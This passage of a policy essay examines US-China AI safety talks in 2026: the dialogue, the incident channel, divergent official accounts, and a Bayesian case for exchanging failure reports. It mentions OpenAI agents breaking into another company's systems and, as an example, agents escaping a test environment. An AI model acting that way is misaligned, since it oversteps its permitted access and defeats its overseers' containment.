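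Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites the Chinese Commerce Ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue. They had already held a first session of the dialogue and agreed to hold the next before the end of November. Putting the trade negotiators in charge gives the dialogue senior leadership and regular meetings, but also makes it easier for either side to use AI safety as a bargaining chip over tariffs.

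Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that the governments hadn't said which agencies would operate it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent had said the talks might cover AI agents that escape human control, and terrorists or criminals acquiring cyber or biological weapons.

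### What happened in November

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

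In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention exchanging testing practices or the incident channel, but it does mention an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and that plan could later include both.

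The Americans described more. Back in Washington on November 20, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

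| Month in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May | A protocol on AI safety | A dialogue between the governments |
| September | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same |
| November | Exchange of testing practices, "joint guardrails" and human involvement in major military action | More communication and coordination, and human control of AI |

Only the September agreement appears in both governments' published texts. The evidence for the exchange of testing practices, which comes closest to sharing a safety technique, is an American official's statement before the summit that he expected it.

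The incident channel was also unfinished. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides still had to settle its details. By the start of December, the two governments had exchanged views, but neither had announced receiving a test, a filter or an incident report from the other, though they may have shared more in private.

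### Chinese readings of the talks

Many Chinese commentators see the American interest in safety as part of an effort to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. They also expected more American restrictions, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

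The prediction about restrictions came true in November. A Chinese commentator quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) said the United States needed to take "concrete steps" to address the problems it had introduced. The explanation about fear is less convincing. A country might want talks that slow its rival because it fears losing its lead or because it is worried about runaway AI agents.

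Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters in an article carried by ThePrint. The question is reasonable after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. It also reverses the usual American view that the United States brings good practice to a less careful China.

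The two governments also disagree about which problems come first and where to discuss them. In September, a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new dialogue reflected the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. China had favored a broader approach that included ethical rules and many countries. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, the spokesman answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

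China's approach has support elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an international consultation that received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. For a country with few computers and engineers, getting access to AI can be more urgent than the risk of a rogue AI agent abroad.

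China presents its freely downloadable models as an answer to that problem. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China.

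Beijing sees China as already sharing safety tools, such as Alibaba's free safety filter, while the United States talks about sharing. But Chinese companies also gain customers and influence from free models, so they would probably release them whatever their government intended toward the United States.

### American doubts

Americans have equally serious reasons for caution. Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says attackers are using them against computer systems. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, and officials remember the espionage scandal that ended the nuclear laboratory exchanges. If the Chinese government can read whatever its companies receive, a technique shared with one laboratory may reach the military.

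In September, Trump said the United States would not share its advances in AI with China, because a country that is far ahead doesn't want to share, VietNamNet reported. This doesn't quite contradict Bessent, who was talking about testing practices rather than better models. But tests can reveal how to get more out of a model, and a Chinese official can't be sure whether Trump or Bessent will decide what counts as an advance.

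MacCarthy and Schonander think modest talks can survive these doubts. They favor exchanging technical practices without formal negotiation, and only on cybersecurity, misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems. Export controls, open-source policy and access to American models would stay off the agenda. This would keep the hardest disputes from blocking exchanges that are easier to agree on. However, this agenda suits Washington better than Beijing, because the American export controls stay in force while nobody discusses them.

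### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed something similar on a larger scale, calling for global cooperation on AI risks, including with China, while the United States kept its export controls. A country can sincerely offer to cooperate while keeping such controls.

The replies show why it is hard to persuade either side. David Sacks dismissed any agreement with China as unverifiable, and the account linked to Chinese state media first wanted proof that safety rules worked on American companies. In Kydd's terms, neither side had seen the other do anything that an untrustworthy government would avoid. An untrustworthy US government would also be willing to call for cooperation while keeping its controls.

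But in the same essay, Amodei also took the kind of step Osgood proposed, committing Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI later started its own program. This answers the Chinese objection in part, since outsiders can now see at least some of how two American companies apply their safety rules. A Chinese developer could respond by admitting independent evaluators too, without having to show anything to an American.

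### Were any of the steps costly?

Attending the Geneva talks required little of either government. A government that wanted to learn about its rival's AI program, or only to look responsible, would have attended even if it had no interest in cooperating.

China gave up slightly more by agreeing to the September dialogue, because it had argued for a leading role for the United Nations and then accepted a private arrangement with Washington. That might disappoint some of the developing countries it hopes to lead. But China also gained recognition as America's equal in AI, so an untrustworthy Chinese government might have made the same choice.

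The United States and China risked little by agreeing to the incident channel, but a government that uses it to report a serious failure at one of its companies gives its rival something to exploit. The first real alert would therefore be much stronger evidence of good faith than the announcement of the channel. If a government stayed silent about an incident that later became public, it would badly damage trust.

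Bessent's statement about testing practices is only talk until one side sends the other a test. The agreement on military AI is also only talk, because neither side has described how it would show that a human was involved. The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but only the American side has described this broader version.

Trump's "joint guardrails" may have been the hardest statement to make, because he had often opposed guardrails and had to reverse himself in public. At the summit in Shenzhen the day before, he had told other leaders the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But he hasn't described the guardrails, so he could later call almost anything a guardrail, and he would have given up little by reversing himself.

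The new chip rule makes these steps harder to interpret but doesn't cancel them. Osgood expected each side to keep its defenses while making friendly gestures. But he also wanted the gestures to be unmistakable, and a promise to exchange practices is easy to overlook in a week when the same government cuts off computing power.

Some observers think easy agreements can build trust too. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen compared farm trade with AI and chips and suggested that the two sides might start with something relatively easy. Buying soybeans is little evidence of whether a country would misuse a safety test. But easy agreements do show whether officials can deliver what their leaders announce, and after three summits in 2026 it was still in doubt whether they could do so for AI.

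### Which technique to exchange next

The safest thing to exchange would be written procedures for testing models before release. Bucknall and colleagues gave protocols their lowest risk ratings. But American companies have already published much of this material, so China would learn little from it about testing or American intentions.

A bioweapons filter would do more for safety, but an untrustworthy government might send one too, because it also fears a pandemic. Suppose 90% of trustworthy governments and 70% of untrustworthy ones would send a filter. A receiver that was 30% sure its rival was trustworthy should be only about 36% sure after receiving one. The filter is still worth sending, mainly for its safety benefit rather than the trust it builds.

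The most informative low-risk exchange is probably a report on an unpublished failure at one of the sender's own companies, together with the test that exposes it. For example, an American company might discover that its AI agents escape a test environment when given a certain kind of impossible task. The US government would send China a description of the failure and the tasks that provoke it, but leave out the model's design and the layout of the company's network. Chinese engineers could then run the same tasks on their own agents to see whether those agents also escape.

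Sending a report that gives away an embarrassing secret would hurt an untrustworthy government more than a trustworthy one, because the untrustworthy one would be helping a rival it meant to exploit. If 60% of trustworthy governments and 15% of untrustworthy ones would send such a report, the receiver's confidence that the sender is trustworthy should rise from 30% to about 63%. These percentages are guesses, but the difference between them matters more than their exact size.

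The sender could withstand a betrayal. China might leak the report to embarrass the United States, or its hackers might try to trigger the failure in American products. The company could fix the flaw before its government sent the report, leaving embarrassment as the main risk. The sender could also cheat by reporting something trivial or inventing an incident, but the receiver would soon notice if the test exposed nothing in any model.

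China might first have to make exceptions to its rules on reporting software flaws, and the United States to its rules on exporting technology. Making these exceptions would itself be a small step that requires some sacrifice.

Washington is better placed to go first if it is as far ahead as Bessent and Trump say, because the side that is ahead loses less if a step fails. Trump draws the opposite conclusion from that lead. Under Osgood's approach, Washington would announce a date, perhaps at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. It would send the report on that date even if Beijing had promised nothing.

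If Beijing replied with a useful report, the two sides could both test a model that anyone can download and compare their results. This would reveal more about each side's skill in elicitation, so it should come after the exchange of reports. They would also have to agree not to use the results as advertising. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones, and Chinese officials might expect the same from a joint test.

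Filters that need regular updates, or help from engineers, could come after that. If Beijing sent nothing back, Washington could offer one more small report later, as Osgood advised, but it should withhold the larger techniques.
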